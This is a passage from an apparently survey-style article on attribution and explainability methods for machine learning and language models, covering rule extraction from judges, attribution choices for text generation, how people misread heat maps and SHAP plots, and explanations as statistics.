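On average, RuleSHAP's top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted one in 57% of cases, compared with 31% for RuleFit, an older method that doesn't use SHAP. For the most complex habits, such as one triggered by ratings of 1, 3 or 5 but not 2 or 4, RuleSHAP's top rule matched in 40% of cases. RuleSHAP was mostly better at recovering the exact form of a rule, since the two methods' top rules picked out the affected topics almost equally well. It also produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, far too many to read as a summary.

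Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, seek plain-language rules that describe how language models judge whether a prompt is harmful. For each decision, a second language model suggests reasons for and against, and a third discards any reason that isn't supported by the words LIME picks out. When one judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish, the resulting explanation was that it did so because of the cutting and despite the cooking context. The method, GloVE, then merges similar reasons from many decisions into general rules.

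Across seven datasets, the rules agreed with one judge's decisions 71% to 98% of the time and with another's 57% to 97%. As with ExSum's validity, these figures need to be compared with chance. Agreement was 95% and 97% on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts, so a single rule that called everything harmful could also do well. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar, agreement was 74% and 60%.

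Gajcin et al. also gave 18 colleagues a set of rules and asked them to predict a judge's decisions on ten XSTest prompts. Those given GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those given rules from an older word-based method were right 58% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Participants found GloVE's rules more useful but struggled to understand them.

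## In a model that writes text, what exactly is being explained?

The loan and sentiment models in the earlier sections produce one output for each input. A language model that writes text produces its answer one token at a time, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If $x$ is the prompt and the answer has three tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(y_1, y_2, y_3 \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

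The first token, $y_1$, is an output in the first factor and an input in the other two. Someone who asks what explains "the output" may mean one token or the whole answer, and may or may not want scores for the tokens the model wrote.

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" explain "noir" because they call for a masculine adjective. The English word "black" also explains it, because it supplies the meaning. Both explanations are correct, but a heat map with high scores for "Le chien est" doesn't show where the meaning of "noir" came from.

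### Five choices behind a score

Nguyen's Attribution Contract, from May 2026, lists five choices that together determine which question a set of scores answers:

- the quantity scored, such as the logit of a token (the raw number from which the model computes its probability)
- what stays fixed while the method varies the rest
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole passage
- the generation process, such as writing from left to right
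- the features that may receive a score.

For the translation, three questions differ in these choices.

| | Next-token question | Prompt-only question | Whole-passage question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Which words, in the prompt or the answer so far, helped to predict "noir"? | Given "Le chien est", which words of the prompt explain "noir"? | Which words of the prompt explain "Le chien est noir"? |
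| Quantity scored | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Sum of the log-probabilities of all the answer's words |
| What stays fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | The whole answer |
| What may receive a score | The prompt and "Le chien est" | The prompt | The prompt |

A fixed word remains in the input and still affects the prediction, but the method never varies it, so it gets no score. An invented model shows what this does to the other scores. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 when "French", "black" and "Le chien est" are present, and let the output for "noir" be

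$$f = 3a + b + 2c + 3bc$$

With everything present, the output is 9. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros splits the interaction $3bc$ evenly between "black" and "Le chien est".

| | "French" | "black" | "Le chien est" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token question | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Prompt-only question | 3 | 4 | no score | 7 |

When "Le chien est" stays fixed, "black" gets the whole interaction and overtakes "French". The scores now sum to 7, because the output would already be 2 with "Le chien est" alone.

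Deleting the 3.5 from the first row would not turn it into an answer to the prompt-only question, because "French" would still rank above "black". *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) makes a similar deletion. It averages scores over all generation steps, keeps those for the prompt, and discards those for the model's own words, leaving their analysis to future work. A reader who sees scores only for the prompt could easily assume that the method held the model's own words fixed.

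Diffusion language models fill in masked text over many steps, so there are more things to explain. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we can ask which words of the prompt explain "Paris", what explains a half-finished version of the text, or at which step the model settled on "Paris". Answering the last question assigns scores to the steps instead of the words.

### The self-attribution fallacy

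Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that the document doesn't contain. A developer computes attribution scores for the invented word, using the document and the summary so far as the input. The words just before the invented one get most of the attribution, so the developer concludes that the document didn't influence it. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for drawing conclusions about the prompt from scores on the model's own words.

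The scores may be correct, since the preceding words did help to predict the next one. But the two questions lead to different fixes. The next-token scores could support changing how the model generates text. If the model misread a passage of the document, the developer needs to find that passage by holding the summary fixed up to the invented word and scoring only the document. Some passage will rank first even if the document had little effect, so the developer should also check how much the output changes without the document.

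Machine translation researchers tested a similar reading before the fallacy had a name. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) divided the credit for each translated word between the source sentence and the translation so far. When the researchers gave the model random text as the start of its translation, the source's share dropped sharply. This suggested that a low source share might be a sign of hallucination, meaning output unrelated to the source.

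The idea failed on hallucinations that a model produced itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, provoked 2,200 of them by misspelling words, capitalising words or inserting a random token. On a scale from 0 to 1, the source's share was about 0.1 higher in these than in the normal translations. A better sign of hallucination was that the credit went to a few source words and hardly changed from one translated word to the next. The hallucinated translations had almost no connection with the source, so the result may not apply to a single invented fact in an otherwise accurate summary.

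Sometimes the words a model has already written help explain its next one. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) examined a model that translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", turning "her" into "zijn" (his). For "zijn", the English word "teacher" scored 0.03, while "leraar" (male teacher), which the model had just written, scored 0.13. They suggest that a bias towards masculine forms caused the error. When they replaced "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the Dutch noun became more important for predicting "haar" (her). But "her" had the highest score for "zijn", at 0.21. These scores have no sign, so they can't show whether "her" made "zijn" more or less likely.

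### How much the scores change with the question

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model, using 120 questions from a public dataset and answers of up to 16 tokens. The scores came from Integrated Gradients, with an embedding of zeros as the baseline. Under the next-token question, the attribution, measured by absolute size, was divided as follows:

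| Part of the input | Share of the attribution |
|---|---|
| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |
| The model's own words | 29% |
| The user's question | 25% |
| The system prompt (standing instructions to the model) | 10% |

Much of the 36% fell on the token that marks the beginning of the text, which attracts attention in many models but carries no content. The 29% probably depends on the length of the answers. The first token of an answer has no earlier answer tokens that could receive credit, and Voita and colleagues found that the share assigned to a translation's own earlier tokens grew as the translation got longer.

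When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the next-token ranking, and on average the two shared only 56% of their top five tokens. Which prompt words rank as most important therefore often depends on whether the answer so far can also receive scores.

The choice of quantity mattered about as much. Nguyen scored the same token by its logit, its log-probability and its probability:

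| Quantities compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The logit $z_y$ concerns one token only, while the log-probability also depends on its competitors:

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

A prompt word that raises every logit equally gets a score for the logit but none for the log-probability. The disagreement between probability and log-probability is more surprising, because one always rises with the other. Their gradients differ only by a factor:

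$$\nabla p_y = p_y \, \nabla \log p_y$$

At any single input, this factor is the same for every word, so plain gradients would give the same ranking. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which $p_y$ changes, so scoring the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is already likely.

All these figures come from one attribution method, one model and short factual answers. They also depend on the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models that write from left to right never learn to treat an embedding of zeros as missing information, whereas a masked diffusion model learns during training to treat its mask token that way.

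### When the scores don't add up

Integrated Gradients should satisfy completeness, but it often failed to in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the actual input, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump. The gradients along the path don't include that jump. If the output were 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, the gradient would be 0 on both halves, and the scores would sum to 0 even though the output had risen by 1.

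Nguyen measured how much of the change in output the scores missed, as a percentage of that change. On 60 of the questions, the median was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so taking more steps didn't reliably help. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the actual input, the median fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. But with the router frozen, the scores describe a network that never switches experts rather than the original one.

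For comparison, Nguyen used Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model whose order of filling in text stays fixed during attribution. In this model, the error generally shrank with more steps, falling from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256 in the base version. The two models also differ in design, size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generation process. Where completeness fails, the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply, but this doesn't make the scores more reliable.

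The incomplete scores could still rank tokens usefully. In a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring tokens first and measures the fall in the output, the scores beat random rankings on 91% of the tokens explained. In an insertion test, which adds the highest-scoring tokens first, they beat random rankings on 78%. Incomplete scores can do well because these tests depend only on the order of the scores, while completeness depends on their sum. If the right scores were 4, 2 and 1 and the method gave 2, 1 and 0.5, it would miss half the total but rank the words correctly. In Nguyen's data, the size of the completeness error was only weakly correlated with success in the tests (-0.26 for deletion and -0.22 for insertion). However, beating a random order is a low standard, and it doesn't support claims about the size of a word's effect.

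### Which question does each method answer?

Nguyen sorts several attribution methods for text generation by the question each one answers. Papers often compare such methods as if they all answered the same question.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) wanted to know which sentences in a set of documents led a model to give a particular response. Their method works like LIME. It removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the resulting probability of the original response. The user's question stays in place and gets no score. They distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence may cause a false statement that nothing in the documents supports.

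*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) scores every earlier token for its part in predicting one target token. It multiplies a measure of how information flows through the network's attention by a weighted sum of how sharply the output curves around the token and how much masking the token changes the prediction. The score is never negative and doesn't correspond to any single change in output.

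*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three methods that apply the same gradient calculation to different quantities. One explains the logit of a chosen word, one the whole distribution over possible next words, and one the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues explain the whole distribution when a line of Dante has many acceptable translations, because explaining the logit of one possible next word would capture only an arbitrary choice among them.

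| Method | Output explained | What may receive a score |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | The whole response or a selected statement | Parts of the supplied documents |
| HETA | One token | All earlier tokens |
| Inseq | Each token in turn | The prompt and, if the user chooses, the answer so far |
| Jacobian Scopes | The next token's logit, the whole distribution or the confidence | All earlier tokens |
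| CAGE | One or more tokens of the answer | The prompt, including its influence through the answer so far |

Inseq is a software toolkit that lets users choose the quantity to explain. A setting also determines whether the model's own words are among the inputs that get scores.

The more recent *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fully defines what it explains as the change in the log-probability of a fixed response when an end-of-text token replaces chosen prompt tokens. The method runs the model on both versions of the prompt and divides the measured change among the replaced tokens. Because it uses the differences between the two runs instead of gradients, the scores sum to the measured change. Each token's share still depends on a rule for dividing interactions, which for products is an even split.

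The contract gives no guidance on which question to ask. For Nguyen, that choice depends on the purpose of the explanation, and the list of questions isn't complete.

### Influence that passes through the answer

Holding the answer so far fixed also hides the prompt's indirect effect on later words. "Noir" is masculine because "chien" is, and the model wrote "chien" because the prompt contained "dog". With "chien" fixed, "dog" may get almost no score for "noir", even though the model would have written "La table est noire" if the prompt had been about a table.

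CAGE, from Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, passes the credit for the model's own words back to the prompt. It first scores every token of the answer against everything before it, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose "noir" gets 0.5 from "black", 0.4 from "chien" and 0.1 from "French", while "chien" gets 0.9 from "dog" and 0.1 from "French". CAGE multiplies along each path, so "dog" receives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of the credit for "noir", "French" receives 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.14, and "black" keeps 0.5. If $A$ is the matrix of direct scores, the total over paths of every length is

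$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

CAGE scores the model's own words in intermediate steps, but its final scores cover only the prompt, although Nguyen describes it as a method that lets the model's own words receive scores. Walker and Ewetz report that CAGE improved the measured quality of attributions by an average of up to 40%. They present it as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, and don't claim that the model multiplies influence in this way. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which removes any word that counted against the output.

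One could instead change the prompt and let the model write a new answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish this from measurements on a fixed text. Their method removes one step of a model's written reasoning at a time and measures how probable the original wording of each later step remains. This explains the text that a user sees and takes much less computation than generating new answers, but it doesn't show what the model would have written without the step. Nguyen likewise advises testing whole-passage scores on the original answer, since generating a new one would test a different claim.

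The problem grows when a model works as an agent over many turns. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline's assistant that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. A single round of attribution gives the highest score to the preceding turn, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The promise depended on the customer's earlier statement about their health and on a booking record retrieved in an earlier step. Tang and colleagues repeat the attribution from each important turn until they reach a message from the user or the system prompt. When they reach the result of a tool, such as a database lookup, they continue from the turn in which the model called that tool. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

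Language models, with some human checking, produced the reference answers for this test by tracing where each piece of information came from. The airline conversations came from GPT-4.1, but the attribution scores came from other models. The results are therefore good evidence that the method can find where a statement's information entered the conversation, but weaker evidence about what GPT-4.1 relied on when it wrote the statement.

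## What do people understand when they see highlighted words?

Schuff and colleagues tested whether people reading a heat map judge a word's importance by its colour alone. They told 50 crowdworkers that a model was classifying reviews as positive or negative. Each participant saw the same 150 short English sentences in a different order, with the words shaded from white to red. Participants rated how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

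A computer chose the colours at random, separately for each participant, without using a model. With real scores, it would be hard to tell whether people were responding to the colour or the word, because a sentiment classifier tends to give high scores to emotional words such as "amazing". With random colours, a full stop is as likely to be dark red as "amazing" is. Random colours also produce maps that make no sense to people, and a real model's behaviour may not make sense to them either.

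Nobody can say which rating is correct for a given shade, so Schuff and colleagues looked instead for anything besides the colour that shifted the ratings. They used a statistical model (an ordinal generalised additive mixed model) that places each rating on a hidden continuous scale:

$$\eta = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + b_p + c_p \cdot \text{colour}$$

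Each $f$ is a curve fitted to the data, and it shrinks to a flat line if its factor makes no difference. The terms $b_p$ and $c_p$ allow for participant $p$ giving higher ratings than other people or responding more strongly to colour. Similar terms cover individual sentences, and others cover pairs of factors. Thresholds divide the range of $\eta$ into the seven ratings. For example, values between 3.29 and 5.15 correspond to a rating of 4. If people responded only to a word's colour, every curve except the first would be flat.

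Colour had by far the largest effect, but five other curves were not flat:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- **Sentence length.** The same shade got a lower rating in a longer sentence.
- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings. People seem to have partly answered a different question, namely how important the word would be to them.
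- **Rank.** A word got a lower rating if other words in the sentence were darker.
- **Practice.** Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences and had not levelled off by the end.

The participants' comments fit these results. One rated a red full stop 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Another counted four shades in a sentence and rated the word by where its shade ranked among them.

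### Replications and neighbouring words

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. They then ran a third study in English with 60 new participants and real Integrated Gradients scores from a sentiment model.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same design to test whether the colours of adjacent words affect how important a word seems. In "New York", for example, a dark "New" might make "York" seem more important. The study used 150 sentences from Wikipedia. One group of 64 participants saw random colours, and another 36 participants saw colours based on the SHAP scores of a language model used as a fact checker. The table shows which influences were statistically significant in each of the five experiments.

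| | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 25 | 60 | 64 | 36 |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Practice | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank of the colour in the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | – | no | – | – |
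| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |

Only word length mattered in all five. The effect of sentiment did not recur with real scores, so the evidence for it is weaker than the first study alone suggests.

In the German study, writing a word entirely in capitals raised its position on the hidden scale by 1.91, and a capital first letter raised it by 0.41. The thresholds are about 1.7 apart on average, so full capitals added roughly one point on the seven-point scale, and a capital first letter added about a quarter of a point. The estimate for full capitals is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.96.

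Neighbouring words affected a word's rating, but the direction varied. When the colours were random, a dark word to the left raised the rating of a moderately coloured word if the two formed a phrase. Dark neighbours outside the phrase lowered it. With SHAP scores, only the neighbour to the right within a phrase had a significant effect. It moved the ratings of faintly coloured words towards its own shade and those of medium-coloured words away from it.

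Jacovi and colleagues report test statistics for these effects, not differences in rating points. With random colours, the F statistic was 581 for the word's own colour, 16 for its length and at most 1.5 for its neighbours. An F statistic measures how clearly the data show an effect, not how large it is, but a gap this wide suggests that neighbours matter far less than colour. People can therefore read a heat map roughly as intended, but they are less reliable when comparing words of similar shade, particularly if one is much longer.

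### Bar charts and corrected colours

In the study with Integrated Gradients, each participant saw 50 sentences as an ordinary heat map, 50 with a bar above each word, and 50 with corrected colours. The bars all had the same width and a fixed top and bottom, and they removed the effect of word length almost entirely.

The colour correction uses the statistical model from the first study. If $u(s, x)$ is the importance people are predicted to see in a word with score $s$ and properties $x$, the predicted bias is

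$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is a neutral set of properties. The procedure makes a word paler if its bias is positive and darker if it is negative. Since changing one word's colour also changes the ranks of the others, it goes through the sentence repeatedly.

With corrected colours, ratings no longer drifted as people saw more sentences, but this is a modest success because the drift was not statistically significant for the ordinary heat maps in this study either. The correction also changed how word length affected ratings, but the new effect distorted them just as much. Neither corrected colours nor bars removed most of the other influences. People still judged words relative to each other when shown bars, although Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to prevent this.

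### Who marked these words, and why?

A rating from 1 to 7 doesn't show what the reader thinks the model did with the word. To address this, Jacovi and Goldberg draw on research into how people explain each other's behaviour. Such explanations have two parts. Causal attribution gives the chain of events, as in "she drank the water". Social attribution adds a purpose or belief, as in "because she was thirsty". People also attribute purposes and beliefs to models. Highlighting encourages this because, in everyday life, people mark text for a reason.

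Jacovi and Goldberg describe two purposes that a reader might assume a highlight has. It could be a summary, made before the decision and containing everything needed to reach it, or evidence, picked out after the decision to support it. The unmarked words played no part in the decision if the highlight is a summary, but they may have if it is evidence.

They again criticise models in which one component selects words and another classifies the text from those words. One example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly classifies it as negative and highlights "disappointed". Suppose that "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, so that changing it to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. Suppose also that the selecting component has learned to imitate highlights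 made by people, who would avoid giving a country as the reason. It then classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed", which leads the second component to the same classification.

This highlight is faithful by the usual standard, but it hides the model's bias against films about Iran. A reader will conclude instead that the model gave too much weight to a negative word.

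The model doesn't behave as people assume when they see the highlight, so the highlight lacks what Jacovi and Goldberg call aligned faithfulness. These assumptions depend on the task and the audience, so the same highlight could be aligned for some readers but not others.

They also tested whether real models of this type could be passing on information in ways no reader would expect. They trained another classifier to guess a model's decision from the pattern of marked and unmarked positions, without seeing any words. It was right 69% of the time for one model of film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 54% of the time for a newer model. This shows that the pattern contains information about the decision, but not that the second component uses it.

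They propose reversing the order, so that the model first decides from the full text and a selector then looks for words from which the same model reaches the same decision. Readers can safely treat this highlight as evidence, but they can't assume it is complete. If "disappointed" alone is enough for a negative verdict, the selector could choose it again and leave "Iran" unmarked.

### What a score leaves the reader to fill in

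Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, extend this account to explanations in general. They start from the categories that people ordinarily use to explain behaviour, which psychologists call folk concepts. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. The speed limit was 20 km/h, but debris covered the camera and the software read the sign as 50. The car then hit a hidden bump at 50 km/h and left the road. A full account of the accident has four parts:

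- **Representation causes** are the things that shaped how the software saw the situation, here the sign, the camera and the debris.
- **The internal representation** is how the software saw it, as a road with a limit of 50.
- **External causes** affected the outcome without affecting the representation, as the bump did.
- **The contrast case** is what the explanation compares the event with, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

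Attribution scores provide representation causes, since they show which parts of the input influenced the model. They don't show how the model represents those parts, and for text they usually leave out the contrast case too. The calculation may use a baseline, but the heat map doesn't show it.

For example, a sentiment model labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the heat map highlights "Mexican". One reader may think the model is responding to a nationality, so "Indian" would change its answer. Another may think it is responding to a type of food, so "fish" would change its answer. The scores are compatible with both interpretations, and a reader who guesses wrong will find out only when the model does something unexpected.

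Jacovi and colleagues therefore judge an explanation instead by whether the reader's picture of the model remains consistent with what the model does on further inputs. So readers should be able to try other inputs and revise their picture, and explanations should supply all the relevant parts of the story. Jacovi and colleagues use invented cases to illustrate what could go wrong, but do not test their account on readers. It is also unclear how to supply the missing representation, because a neural network may have nothing that corresponds neatly to "nationality" or "food".

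### What people infer from SHAP plots

Readers of SHAP plots for tabular data fill in missing information too. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a SHAP plot for an applicant who wanted a higher credit card limit. All nine could tell which features had contributed most and whether each had raised or lowered the applicant's score. But four also used the plot to predict what would happen if a feature increased, and three used it to decide what the applicant should change. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values, so the applicant should increase them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference, from the sign of a feature's contribution to the direction of its effect, is unreliable.

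Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, 158 of them with SHAP plots. Each person answered ten questions about two applicants, and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". For a SHAP plot, that was the correct answer to six of the questions. Those six were about the effect of increasing a feature, the change needed for a better score, and the model's behaviour towards other applicants.

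Before the test, one group saw only example plots with a short note on what the plots show. A second group could also ask a chatbot questions. If the plot couldn't answer a question, the chatbot explained why. For the third group, the chatbot gave the same explanation and then showed a different kind of plot that could answer the question. No one could use the chatbot during the test.

| Preparation | Correct on what the SHAP plot shows | Correct on what it cannot show |
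|---|---|---|
| Plot and note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot explains the plot's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot also shows a suitable plot | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Someone who always chose "cannot tell" would get every question in the last column right and every question in the middle column wrong. Both columns improved, so the chatbot did more than make people cautious. Some of the gain over the first group may come from spending longer on the task, about 16 minutes instead of 10. But the two chatbot groups took almost the same time, so time is unlikely to explain their 16-percentage-point difference. Even with the best preparation, people drew unsupported conclusions on about a third of the questions that couldn't be answered from the plot.

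Extra plots without an explanation of their limits helped less. In the interviews, participants who saw three kinds of plot side by side tended to rely on a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed.

### Turning scores into prose

Some people would prefer a written explanation to a plot. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) consulted experts about explanations under the EU's data protection law. Participants found SHAP plots confusing, and one asked for written explanations instead. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds generated text to the plots. In a survey of seven people, those without expertise found the plots easier to understand with text, especially text adapted to their background. The experts noticed little difference between generic and adapted text. The survey measured how well people felt they understood the plots, which can differ from how well they actually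 understood them.

A language model that writes such text can get the scores wrong. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) gave tables of SHAP scores from five datasets to five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to explain each prediction using the four most important features. One narrative about a student gave the wrong value for how often the student went out, described a negative contribution from weekend drinking as positive, and swapped the order of two features.

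He and Martens built a system to find and correct such errors. A language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text, and a simple program compares them with the table. The narrator then rewrites the text using a list of the errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of narratives containing errors by 90%.

A narrative that passes this check can still claim more than the scores support. It might correctly report that weekend drinking lowered the predicted grade and then add that drinking leaves less time for study. The rank, sign and value all match the table, so the system would score the text as 100% faithful, although the reason came from the language model. The 90% therefore measures how many contradictions the system removed, not how often the prose adds unsupported claims. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) also measures faithfulness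 by value, sign and rank. It raises the possibility that language models reverse counterintuitive signs, and more often for some social groups than for others.

Accurate and fluent prose may not help anyone make better decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations from SHAP scores, then stood in for human readers in five tasks, making 2,730 judgements in all. In the first task, the two models estimated a forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time with the scores and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the prose, which is not a significant difference.

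The prose didn't improve accuracy in any of the five tasks. In one, it appeared to make the readers worse at noticing that a forecast was unreliable because the input was unusual. Lukassen and colleagues also report that the prose raised the readers' confidence, and that a control text without useful content had a similar effect. In the first task, though, most of the rise in confidence came from the scores and accuracy figures, and the prose didn't add significantly to it. The readers were fairly old language models, so the study is only weak evidence about people.

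*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for the scores themselves. In a study of 3,735 cases in which people worked with an AI system, explanations based on Shapley values made analysts more confident but did not improve their performance.

### Lay readers or trained users?

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should be designed around how readers naturally interpret them. According to the folk-concepts account, if people will inevitably understand a model by analogy with human behaviour, designers should anticipate this and provide whatever the reader would otherwise guess. Others see scores as statistics and think people should learn what the scores measure before using them, as they would with any technical tool.

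The case for writing explanations that lay readers can understand is strongest when a decision affects them, since a loan applicant can't be expected to study game theory first. But an explanation that is easy to read can still mislead. In the earlier study of 200 people by Xuan and colleagues, participants found feature importance easier to understand than diagrams of the model or examples of changes that would reverse a decision, but it misled them more.

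Limiting scores to experts wouldn't prevent misreadings either. Sarpong and Commey found published applied papers claiming that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. People who read about the credit card applicants made the same kind of mistake. The disagreement depends partly on how much training helps. The chatbot study suggests that a few minutes of instruction about a plot's limits can help laypeople considerably, but Xuan and colleagues haven't yet repeated the study with experts.

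The answer may also depend on what the explanation is for. Predicting how a model will respond to a change requires an accurate understanding of the scores, but contesting a decision may require less. Participants in *The explanation dialogues* thought that even customers who didn't fully understand SHAP plots could use them to see where to ask further questions.

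## Why do papers leave the interpretation step unstated?

People can't be taught to read attribution scores until someone writes down what the scores mean. Haufe and colleagues observe that papers introducing attribution methods rarely state which conclusions a method supports, or under which assumptions. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, trace this omission to the lack of an agreed meaning for many of these methods.

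### Explanations as statistics

A statistic such as the mean reduces a dataset to a few numbers. Bordt and colleagues describe explanations in the same way, except that an explanation summarises a function. It takes the model $f$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and one particular input $x$, and returns a short list of numbers:

$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

Gradients, LIME and SHAP all fit this definition, as do a model's error rate and measures of its fairness, but fitting it doesn't make a number useful. In their terms, a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. The error rate has an interpretation because a model with a low error rate will probably label the next case correctly.

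Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision, so they answer "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" This answer is clearly limited to that input, because another might need a different change. Attribution methods are supposed to answer "Which features are important?", but it is unclear how their scores relate to that question.

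People misread even statistics that have a clear interpretation. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. Many people mistake it for the probability that there is no real effect. Suppose researchers test 100 drugs, of which 10 work. They detect 8 of the 10, and 5% of the other 90 (4.5 on average) pass the test by chance. Then 36% of the positive results are false, even though each has a p-value below 0.05. Statisticians can correct this mistake because they agree on what a p-value means. A SHAP score has an equally exact definition, but researchers don't agree on which everyday claim about importance it supports.

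### Do the formulas agree?

Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal concept. Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close. One is a convergence argument, in which people formalise the concept independently and arrive at equivalent formulas. In the 1930s, Gödel, Church and Turing gave very different definitions of what a mechanical procedure can compute, and the definitions covered exactly the same functions. This agreement is a strong reason to think they had captured the idea of computability.

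Different attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had seen methods disagree about the top features, their order or their signs. All but one said that score values were not comparable between methods. So they knew that the formulas measured different things, but they still expected them to agree about which features were important. When 24 data scientists then had to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

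In newer work, different methods agree only partially at best. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores 116 internal features of a network instead of words. Pairwise rank correlations between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The weights of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the same features, had almost no correlation with any of the three.

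Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods can't all formalise the same concept. But each could formalise a different meaning of "important", so their disagreement is a stronger reason to avoid using the word without qualification than to reject every formula.

### What the Shapley axioms settle

The other kind of argument is derivation. It starts from properties that any formalisation of the concept should have and proves that only one formula has them all. Cox's theorem, for example, derives the rules of probability from requirements on degrees of belief. Shapley values come with a theorem of this kind, and papers often cite it as the reason to use them. The theorem has four axioms, where $v(S)$ is again the output when only the features in $S$ are present:

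- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to the output with all features present minus the output with none, which is completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every combination of the others get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if $v$ is the sum of two such functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

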